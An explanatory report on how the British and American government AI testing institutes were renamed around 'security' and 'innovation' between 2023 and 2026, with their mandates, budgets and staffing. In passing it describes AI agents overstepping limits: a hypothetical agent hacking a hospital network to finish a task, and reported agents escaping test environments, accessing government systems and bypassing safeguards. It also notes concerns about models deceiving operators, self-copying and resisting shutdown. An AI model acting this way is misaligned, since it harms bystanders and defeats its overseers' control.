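# Presenting AI Safety as Security to Protect It Under Hostile Governments

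## What does it mean to present AI safety as security?

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing artificial intelligence from causing harm, through technical methods, policies and guidelines. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* gives examples of harm ranging from hiring software that penalises résumés containing the word "women" to pathogens engineered with AI. The term entered mainstream politics in 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and set up a public institute to test advanced models. The United States created a counterpart. In 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from the institutes' names and began to explain their work in terms of national security threats, crime and, in the United States, competition with foreign rivals.

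Security framing means justifying AI safety work by pointing to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some people in AI safety think it saved the two bodies from being closed while governments turned against regulation. Others fear that it narrowed what those bodies may study.

### Kinds of harm

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that such models differ from conventional tools because they can serve many purposes rather than perform one task. For example, the same model may help with both tutoring and theft.

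Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment is a fault in which a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment can lead to loss of control but does not always, because operators can switch off many misaligned programs. Domestic harms are harms to people in ordinary life, such as discrimination, fraud or emotional dependence on chatbots.

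Suppose a user asks a model to help break into a hospital's computer network, and the model helps. This is misuse, and safety and security specialists would both consider it their responsibility. There is an attacker to catch and a victim to protect, and the developer can train the model to refuse. Now suppose a company gives an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human instruction) a routine job, and the agent breaks into the same network to finish the job quickly. The hospital suffers the same damage, but nobody meant to attack it. There is no criminal to deter or foreign state to blame, and the remedy is mostly to change how the developer trains, confines and monitors the agent.

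Cases of this second kind have already happened. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the minister for AI, raises the case of several OpenAI agents that escaped the limits of a test in July 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed agents that had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

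Some tests cover both hospital cases, because a model that cannot get into a network poses no danger with or without a malicious user. A body concerned only with attackers will test what a model can do for someone who wants to cause harm. To catch the errant agent, it must also test what the model tends to do when nobody wants harm. The biased hiring program involves no intrusion and no enemy, so a security body has little reason to look at it.

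The word "security" is also ambiguous. Engineers use "AI security" to mean protecting models from hacking, data theft and tampering, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*. Ministers use the word to mean protecting the country and its citizens from what AI makes possible, and they decide which harms it covers. The British government counts fraud, ordinarily considered a domestic harm, as a security matter because it is a crime, but it left out algorithmic discrimination.

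### Two institutes without regulatory power

The British institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test models before and after release, and had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to Narayan's (2025) parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*. The American center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, using the Trump administration's term for AI. The center runs unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and concentrates on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity,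 biology and chemical weapons.

Neither body is a regulator. Both rely on voluntary testing agreements, under which a developer gives a government body access to its models for evaluation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the British institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models, and that only legislation could give it that power. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents, and does not oblige a company to act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one.

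This weakness helps explain why vocabulary came to matter so much. A regulator with statutory powers can outlast a minister who dislikes its name, but these two bodies relied on the goodwill of companies for access and of ministers for their existence. Peter Kyle, Britain's Technology Secretary, renamed the British institute in a speech. NIST records that Howard Lutnick, the American Commerce Secretary, re-established the American one under a new name.

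### The hostile turn in Washington

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023. According to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, the order set out principles for governing AI, provided for developers to share model safety information with the government, directed agencies to study risks, and included protections for workers and consumers. Its repeal had been expected since the transition, when the incoming team complained that it stifled innovation.

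The repeal itself is little evidence of what the new administration thought of testing models. It takes up one line in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), a list of 78 orders and memoranda, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The preamble criticises diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but doesn't mention AI.

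*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump's order of 23 January, made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Presidential advisers had to review everything that agencies had done under the Biden order and produce an action plan within 180 days. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy. The word "safety" does not appear in the order, but because national security is a declared purpose, an official who wanted to save a testing programme from the review could make the obvious argument that it served national security.

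Vice President JD Vance made the hostility explicit on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said his subject was "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and he was glad to find a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's conversations. The line most people remember, which heads *The Spectator*'s transcript, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, is "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

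Yet Vance did not dismiss every danger. In a passage reproduced in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused hostile foreign adversaries of using AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and of stealing the technology to strengthen their militaries. He promised that the administration would block such efforts "full stop". Because he mocked safety and embraced security in the same speech, anyone in Washington who worked on AI risk could tell that the administration would be more receptive to the word "security".

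The staff of the American institute faced an immediate threat. They had not been invited to Paris, Axios reported, and the administration was preparing mass dismissals of probationary employees, which included most of them because the institute was new. It was unclear whether they had been singled out for working on AI safety, since the same dismissals were under way across the federal government. A former senior Commerce official described the administration as "allergic" to the word "safety".

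### Britain's different position

Britain renamed its institute three days after Vance spoke, but its government was not hostile to the institute. Before the renaming, ministers had told a Commons committee that they would consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models and would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

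The government wanted economic growth. It announced the new name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, whose title refers to its domestic programme, alongside an agreement under which the AI company Anthropic would explore uses of its models in public services. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle argued that businesses will adopt AI only if they can trust it, so work on security speeds adoption. He assured companies that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access".

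Good relations with Washington were probably the other motive, though the evidence is circumstantial. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, read the renaming as part of a strategy of aligning with Trump, and noted that Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* reports Politico's observation that new wording on the institute's website matched themes in Vance's speech. Kyle said the new name fitted what most people would expect such an institute to do, but the dates favour Meyer's reading.

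If the American center survived a government that disliked its purpose, its new security language may have helped. The British institute faced no such government, so its survival is much weaker evidence that security language offers protection.

### Name, tasks and control

People use "security framing" to mean a change in what AI safety work is called, what tasks it includes, or who is in charge of it, and any of these can happen without the others.

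British officials acknowledged only a change of name. Kyle said in the UK government's press release that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, added that its focus had been on security from the start.

The institute's tasks changed too. The same press release announced a new team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Meyer recalled that the institute had earlier taken on such social questions and invited grant applications on them. He also wrote, prematurely, that it no longer seemed to be concerned with AI running out of control. His article first appeared hours before Kyle spoke in Munich, where Kyle listed threats to human control among the institute's subjects and called losing control of advanced systems "catastrophic". Ten days later, in a letter to the chair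 of a Commons committee, Kyle (2025) again mentioned risks from the models themselves, though at the end and as a future concern. He assigned bias to other programmes in his department, so the institute's mandate still included loss of control but no longer covered discrimination.

A change in who is in charge can matter more than either, because whoever runs a body appoints its head, sees its results and decides what the public may read. The British institute began under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which published its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. It now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the official page *AI Security Institute*. The move brought it closer to the prime minister, not to the army or the intelligence services. The American center has changed its name twice without leaving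 NIST. In both countries, defence and intelligence agencies are partners of the testers but do not run them. Partnership can still affect what the public learns. When Kyle told the British institute to test models from any country, open or closed, he added that it would share the results with allies but could not discuss them in public.

### Framing by choice and by order

Advocates may adopt security language because they expect it to persuade. When Tech Brew asked safety groups for comment in the week after the British renaming, several restated their case in terms agreeable to the Trump administration. Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit, presented export controls on chips and support for domestic chip production as steps towards "AI safety and security". Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute mentioned a strategic advantage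 over China alongside preventing catastrophic risks. The German Marshall Fund later advised Europeans seeking cooperation with Americans to speak of catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy rather than "AI safety".

Ministers can also impose the language, as Kyle and Lutnick did. Advocates can drop the language as soon as it stops helping them, but the staff of a public body cannot drop a mandate. Who chose the language also affects who deserves credit. If a minister had already decided to keep a testing body and only wanted a more acceptable name for it, the advocates' choice of words may have made no difference to its survival. In practice the two cases are hard to separate, because advocates often welcome what ministers impose. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, responded to the American renaming of June 2025 by praising "the continuation of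 the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

The argument for presenting AI safety as security is that a government unwilling to pay for "safety" may pay for "security". Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon is useful whatever the office doing it is called. Expert staff and access to unreleased models are also hard to regain once lost, so keeping them is worth a concession on wording.

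The worry is that the wording will affect the work itself, and that officials who hear only about hackers and weapons will fund work on those threats, leaving misalignment at the margin and no one clearly responsible for domestic harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told Meyer that the narrower approach risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed".

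The survival of one of these bodies doesn't by itself show that the tactic worked. Stronger evidence would be an official who gave security as the reason for sparing it, or similar programmes that lacked a security argument and fared worse. A programme that had a security argument and suffered anyway would be evidence against the tactic. A possible example comes from early 2025, when Axios reported that planned cuts at NIST were also expected to hit more than half of the people working to bring semiconductor manufacturing back to the United States, work that clearly bears on national security.

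Comparing the institutes' projects before and after the renaming, especially those on misalignment and domestic harms, would help to assess this worry. So would checking whether any other office took up the work the institutes dropped, and whether a later minister widened their tasks again. By October 2026, the word "safety" had begun to return in London. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) called the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority". Only the institute's tasks and budget would show whether the speech also restored any of the work.

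## What did the British and American governments change?

Britain kept most of its institute's written tasks, dropped work on bias and added work on crime. The United States gave its institute a new purpose and new tasks concerning foreign rivals, and renamed it a second time in 2026.

The British change is easier to trace because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a detailed remit in November 2023, which Peter Kyle revised in a press release, a speech and a letter in February 2025. Descriptions of the American institute's original mandate are shorter. The German Marshall Fund quotes its mission, to "define and advance the science of AI safety". According to GZERO Media's *Trump plans firings at NIST, tasked with overseeing AI*, the institute tested advanced systems for safety and security and set standards for safe development. The US Department of Commerce's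 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (June 2025) and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) set out its new mandate.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| British purpose | To "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI | To build evidence on "the most serious risks" and help keep the country safe |
| British list of risks | Misuse for cybercrime, weapons and disinformation; harm to society; weak safeguards; loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse; loss of control in Kyle's speech but not in the press release |
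| Subjects Britain excluded | None | Bias and freedom of speech |
| British partners | AI companies, universities, civil society groups, unnamed defence and security specialists | AI companies, the Home Office, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Laboratory for AI Security Research |
| American purpose | To advance the science of AI safety | To "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" and serve as industry's main contact in government |
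| American list of risks | Unsafe or insecure advanced systems | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' systems |
| Subjects the United States excluded | None | No formal list, but NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from an agreement with outside researchers |
| American partners | A consortium of outside researchers | The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies; from July, also the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation |
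| American task abroad | Membership of a network of AI safety institutes | Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation and securing American dominance of AI standards |

### Britain drops bias and adds crime

Britain launched the institute on 2 November 2023, with the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among its first partners, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its functions were to test advanced models, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its early tests would measure how much a model could help criminals and weapon-makers, how it might harm society, how well its safeguards held, and whether people could lose control of it. To assess loss of control, the department wanted to know whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to attempts to stop it. The department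 also considered tracking whether AI could speed up the building of more powerful AI.

Harm to society made up a quarter of the testing plan. The department proposed to examine psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to trust in institutions, before and after a model's release. It planned to build on work by several British bodies, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which later criticised the narrowing. Its suggested research projects included ways to find bias in training data and to reduce the filter bubbles that personalised assistants might create.

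The 2023 remit included both "AI safety" and "AI security", and it also defined them. "AI safety" covered almost any kind of harm, deliberate or accidental, while "AI security" had only the engineers' meaning of protecting AI systems from attack. The later renaming doesn't fit these definitions well, because Kyle used the new name more loosely, for "serious AI risks with security implications".

The UK government's press release of 14 February 2025 gave four examples of such risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The written mandate on crime had grown, since the 2023 remit covered weapons and cyberattacks but mentioned only "cyber-criminality" in general, not fraud or child sexual abuse. The new list omitted disinformation and persuasion, which the department had listed in 2023 among the capabilities useful to malicious actors.

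The main addition was a new criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. It would look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children, and the government planned to outlaw owning AI tools optimised for that purpose. In Munich, Kyle said that reports of such AI-generated material found by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had quadrupled in a year. He also described attackers who stole $25 million by mimicking bank officials on a live deepfake video call. A mandate limited to foreign enemies and weapons would not have covered these harms to people in ordinary life.

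Kyle also named defence and cyber partners. In 2023 the department had promised only to draw on "the defence and national security community". Now the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, would help assess what frontier AI can do in sciences with both military and civilian uses. The National Cyber Security Centre would contribute expertise on attacks, and the institute would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research. Some of this cooperation may have begun before the announcement. In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Kyle (2025) wrote in the present tense that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with the defence laboratory.

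Excluding bias removed existing tasks from the institute's work, because the 2023 remit had explicitly covered bias and discrimination. Freedom of speech had never been part of the remit. The nearest subjects were disinformation and trust in institutions, and the remit did not include judging what people may say. Kyle probably mentioned freedom of speech to reassure critics who associated AI safety with censorship.

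In his letter, Kyle named the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance as the places for work on bias. The challenge supports the development of "socio-technical solutions" to discrimination, which deal with social conditions as well as software. The assurance work is about adopting AI safely and responsibly across the economy. Kyle did not say that either would test frontier models for bias before and after release, as the institute had planned to do.

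### Had the British institute always been about security?

The UK government was less consistent than Kyle, who said the work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, who said the focus had always been on security. In the press release, the government said that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of British AI policy "from today". Ten days later, it told Parliament in a written statement that national security "will continue to be a driving principle", and that the new name better matched the team's essential remit and "the priorities they have always focussed on".

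Kyle's claim fits the remit on weapons, cyberattacks, safeguards and loss of control, but not on harm to society. Hogarth's claim is easier to defend because it was about emphasis. The 2023 remit put misuse first among its testing priorities and argued that only governments could test for national security dangers, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. Both men may have accurately described most of the staff's daily work. But the institute had published a plan to study discrimination, and after February 2025 it was no longer allowed to make that a focus.

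Kyle kept loss of control in the mandate. Only the press release omits it; the statement to Parliament, the speech and the letter all include risks that come from the models themselves.

The institute's *About us* page describes its work more broadly than any of these announcements. The AI Safety Institute's version repeated the aim of minimising surprise to Britain and humanity. The AI Security Institute's version replaced that aim with a mission to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and to develop and test ways of reducing those risks. The new mission doesn't mention humanity, but the word "security" appears only in the institute's name. The exclusion of bias from the institute's work comes from what Kyle said in February 2025, not from this mission.

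### NIST rewrites an agreement

NIST changed its vocabulary three months before the American institute changed its name. In early March 2025, it sent a new cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint work, to members of the institute's consortium of outside researchers, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. WIRED broke the story, which EMEA Tribune reprinted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. The new agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members. It also dropped developing tools to authenticate content, trace its origin and label synthetic material.

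Later accounts made the instruction sound stronger. Biometric Update wrote that NIST had told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. B&T's *Trump Wants America First AI* wrote that NIST had told them to avoid considering the terms. WIRED's account, the original and most specific, describes new wording in a contract. That is milder than a ban on research, though a scientist who wanted to stay in the consortium would have understood what the agency now wanted.

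Britain told its scientists to leave questions of bias to others, while the American agreement kept the subject but changed what it meant by bias. The previous version had encouraged researchers to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth inequality. The new one asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The words about flourishing and competitiveness echo Trump's order of 23 January 2025.

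### Lutnick's statement

Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. Its name contains neither "safety" nor "security", and the headline of the statement described it as "Pro-Innovation" and "Pro-Science". Lutnick complained, without giving an example, that people had for too long used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", and he promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence, he said the center would ensure that commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

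So the man who re-established the center treated national security as an excuse for regulation and also as a reason for testing. Kyle had presented the British institute mainly as protection for the public. Lutnick presented the American one mainly as a service to companies, their "primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research, and gave it six tasks:

- Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards.
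- Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks".
- Assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
- Look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways into a system).
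- Develop and run evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.
- Represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and work for American dominance of international AI standards.

Much of this list is about other countries' AI systems, influence and regulations. It does not mention misalignment or loss of control. The closest item is an instruction to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. A tester searching a Chinese model for hidden behaviour could use some of the same methods to find out whether an American model was concealing its aims, but Lutnick did not include that in the list.

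The American mandate of June 2025 did not forbid work on loss of control. It listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of demonstrable risks, so other risks could qualify if someone demonstrated them. Loss of control was harder to demonstrate than hacking at the time, since much of the concern was about future systems. The agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 would make the case easier.

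A week after the announcement, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, had a slide on the change for a meeting of the agency's advisory committee. The slide's three points covered Lutnick's plan, the center's role as industry's main contact and its continued place inside the agency (NIST, 2025). It did not mention national security.

### The Action Plan brings back interpretability and control

The White House published its Action Plan seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, and the plan restored some of the research missing from his list. According to an encyclopedia entry, *AI Action Plan*, DARPA would start a programme on interpretability, control and robustness with the center and the National Science Foundation. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour. Control covers methods of keeping a system within limits, and robustness is the ability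 to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. The plan also made these subjects priorities for the government's next strategic plan on AI research.

Researchers who worry about misalignment want much of the same work, because a company that can't see why a model acts as it does will struggle to tell whether the model has acquired aims of its own. The White House began from military concerns. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University centre on technology and security, summarises the plan's reasoning that unpredictable AI systems are hard to use where the national security stakes are high. A commander has reason to distrust a system that nobody can explain, whether or not an enemy has tampered with it.

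Specialists in AI policy welcomed the passage's proposals. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) called it "great to see" and wanted the programme to go further, to cover subjects such as interactions among several AI agents. LawAI, a legal research institute, said each of the plan's three proposed actions on interpretability seemed useful for the security of frontier AI. The plan put DARPA in charge, with the center as a collaborator, so it did not by itself turn the center into a laboratory for studying misalignment.

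The center's testing role appears in another part of the plan. The White House's list of headings, also titled *AI Action Plan*, groups the evaluation of "National Security Risks in Frontier Models" with export controls and countering Chinese influence. The German Marshall Fund interprets this as directing the center to evaluate frontier systems for such risks. The plan also assigned the center to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. According to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, the center would join the Department of Energy and the National Security Council in judging what foreign frontier AI projects mean for national security.

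The plan gave NIST itself a task closer to the March agreement. It called for the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. CSET points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. However, the White House partly reversed NIST's March change on synthetic content. The German Marshall Fund notes that the plan recommended new guidelines on deepfakes and benchmarks for forensic work, four months after NIST had dropped content authentication from its partners' agreement.

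### Later renamings, from "safety" to "super intelligence"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which connects government testers, also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States remained a member alongside eight other countries and the European Union, according to the German Marshall Fund. The new name includes neither Britain's "security" nor America's "innovation", which may have made it easier for the members to accept.

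NIST's consortium kept "Safety" in its name for about a year after the March agreement dropped the term. In 2026 the agency renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, changed its scope and called for members, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

The American center was renamed a second time for a different reason, an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, gives the order's number as 14434. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, but Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call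 AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order applies the term to whatever American law already defines as AI. Agencies must change their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a legal definition to Congress.

The reasons given had little to do with safety. Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and "super" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc reports that the order cites no other consultation.

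The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, soon afterwards. NIST last edited its long-standing page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order, presumably to change the title. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the center's new name on 12 October, so the change probably came within two weeks. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the old name as in use "until recently". Replacing "AI" with "SI" in the old name would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation. The new name instead keeps the sound of the old abbreviation and puts "innovation" before "standards".

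Other parts of the government applied the order unevenly. The State Department extended it to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), although Trump had called people who refused the new term "the enemy".

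The center's tasks changed less than its name. NIST's description of CAISSI still includes the unclassified evaluations and the "demonstrable risks" from June 2025. On 24 November the center asked for public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using AI, for example in making a weapon (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

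## Did the institutes keep their money, staff and access to models?

Both institutes were still open in December 2026 and still had agreements with leading American developers. Britain gave its institute about eight times as much money a year as the American center received, and the institute's staff had grown since it was renamed. The center's budget had barely changed, several people had left, and it had no permanent director, although more companies had agreed to let it test their models.

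### The American budget

The center's money comes from NIST's AI budget, which Congress sets. For fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the instruction that "up to $10,000,000" should go to expanding that work through the center. That is a maximum, so NIST could spend less on the center without defying Congress.

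Congress had set the same $10 million maximum for the AI Safety Institute in its March 2024 spending law, so the maximum did not change when the institute was renamed. ABC News still gave the figure as $10 million a year in November 2026. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the center's existing base funding slightly higher, at $11 million, about a fifth of the agency's AI budget.

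In fiscal year 2025, the year of the threatened dismissals and the first renaming, NIST committed only about three-quarters of its AI money, $38 million of $51 million. Its research programmes as a whole committed 98 per cent of what Congress gave them. NIST planned to catch up in 2026 by committing $70 million, well above its new funding for that year. These totals cover all of NIST's AI work, so it is unclear how much of the delay affected the center.

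For fiscal year 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress to more than double the center's budget, from $11 million to $27 million. Of the extra $16 million, $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

It was the only programme increase in NIST's request. The administration wanted to cut the agency's quantum research by 32 per cent, its biotechnology research by 35 per cent, and its total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, although two-thirds of the total cut came from the end of one-off projects that members of Congress had chosen.

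In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gave the center's proposed total as $28 million. The two figures probably describe the same plan. NIST's AI budget would rise by $17 million from what Congress approved for 2026, or by $16 million from that sum adjusted for inflation.

Congress had approved neither figure by early December. A stopgap law was keeping agencies running until 11 December, and negotiators had not settled the amounts for 2027, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had backed a bill to authorise $20 million a year. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

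### The British budget

Four months after the British institute was renamed, the Treasury's Spending Review of June 2025 gave it £240 million over four years, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) set out annual funding of £66 million for 2025/26, then £60 million a year until March 2030.

The institute's budget was therefore due to fall by 9 per cent after its first full year under the new name, and then to stay flat in cash terms. If inflation were 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26. According to a footnote, the money is for planned activity "to maintain current operations".

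Most other bodies in DSIT's plan did better than the institute. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious early-stage science, was to rise from £184 million to £400 million. Apart from the institute, the only item due to fall in 2026/27 was Britain's contribution to European Union programmes, partly because a temporary guarantee scheme was ending. DSIT warned that its figures were a guide and that it might move money between years or programmes.

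Accounts of the institute often give a much larger number. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that £360 million of government money, about $480 million, backs it. This total must cover more than one year. If it includes the £66 million for 2025/26 and the £240 million for 2026 to 2030, £54 million remains for everything before April 2025, which is less than the institute received in 2025/26 alone. On that reading, its annual funding rose in the year after the renaming and then fell slightly.

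The New York Times reports the £360 million alongside the roughly $10 million that the American center was to receive in 2026. Because the British figure covers several years, the 48-to-1 ratio between them overstates the difference in annual spending. The table uses the newspaper's exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound.

| Comparison | American center | British institute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
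| One year, using the sum Congress allowed for 2026 | $10 million | £60 million ($80 million) | 8 to 1 |
| One year, using NIST's own base | $11 million | £60 million ($80 million) | 7 to 1 |
| One year, if Congress grants the 2027 request | $27 million | £60 million ($80 million) | 3 to 1 |
| One American year against the British total | $10 million | £360 million ($480 million) | 48 to 1 (misleading) |

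The first line matches ABC News' estimate that the American center receives about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. With the British figure for 2025/26, which overlaps the first half of the American fiscal year, the share is closer to a ninth.

The British figures may have changed since October 2025, because DSIT drew them up before the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. The government has also funded other work on AI security, so a ministry that wants to spend more under that label now has several programmes to choose from. A plan of 24 October 2026 assigned £415 million to four programmes, including £70 million for a centre for tracking software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

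### Dismissals and departures in Washington

In February 2025, the American institute faced threatened dismissals that could have removed most of its staff, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left. Axios noted that other agencies had dismissed people and then brought them back, so any dismissals at the institute might also have been reversed.

The institute still existed when Lutnick renamed it in June. NIST's staffing figures suggest that AI fared better than the rest of the agency. Between 2025 and 2026, NIST's AI posts rose from 81 to 93, while posts across its research programmes fell from 2,675 to 2,450. These figures do not show how many of the original staff stayed, because they count posts rather than people and cover the whole AI programme, of which the center is only one part. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the center had "experienced departures", without giving a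 number.

Its leadership has been less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department picked Chris Fall instead. ABC News reports that Burns was hired and then fired within days.

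The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell points out that Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". The timing makes Burns' connection to Anthropic a plausible reason for the reversal, but no official has confirmed it.

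Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned after about three months, and his departure was confirmed on 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the center (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman still held both jobs in November. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

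An acting head can sign agreements and approve tests. But Raman also runs an agency with more than 2,500 staff, and a researcher considering a job at the center could not know who would lead it a few months later.

### Staff and leaders in London

The British institute had about 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times. Its staff appears to have grown after the renaming. In December 2025, its director wrote that the team had grown during the year (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*).

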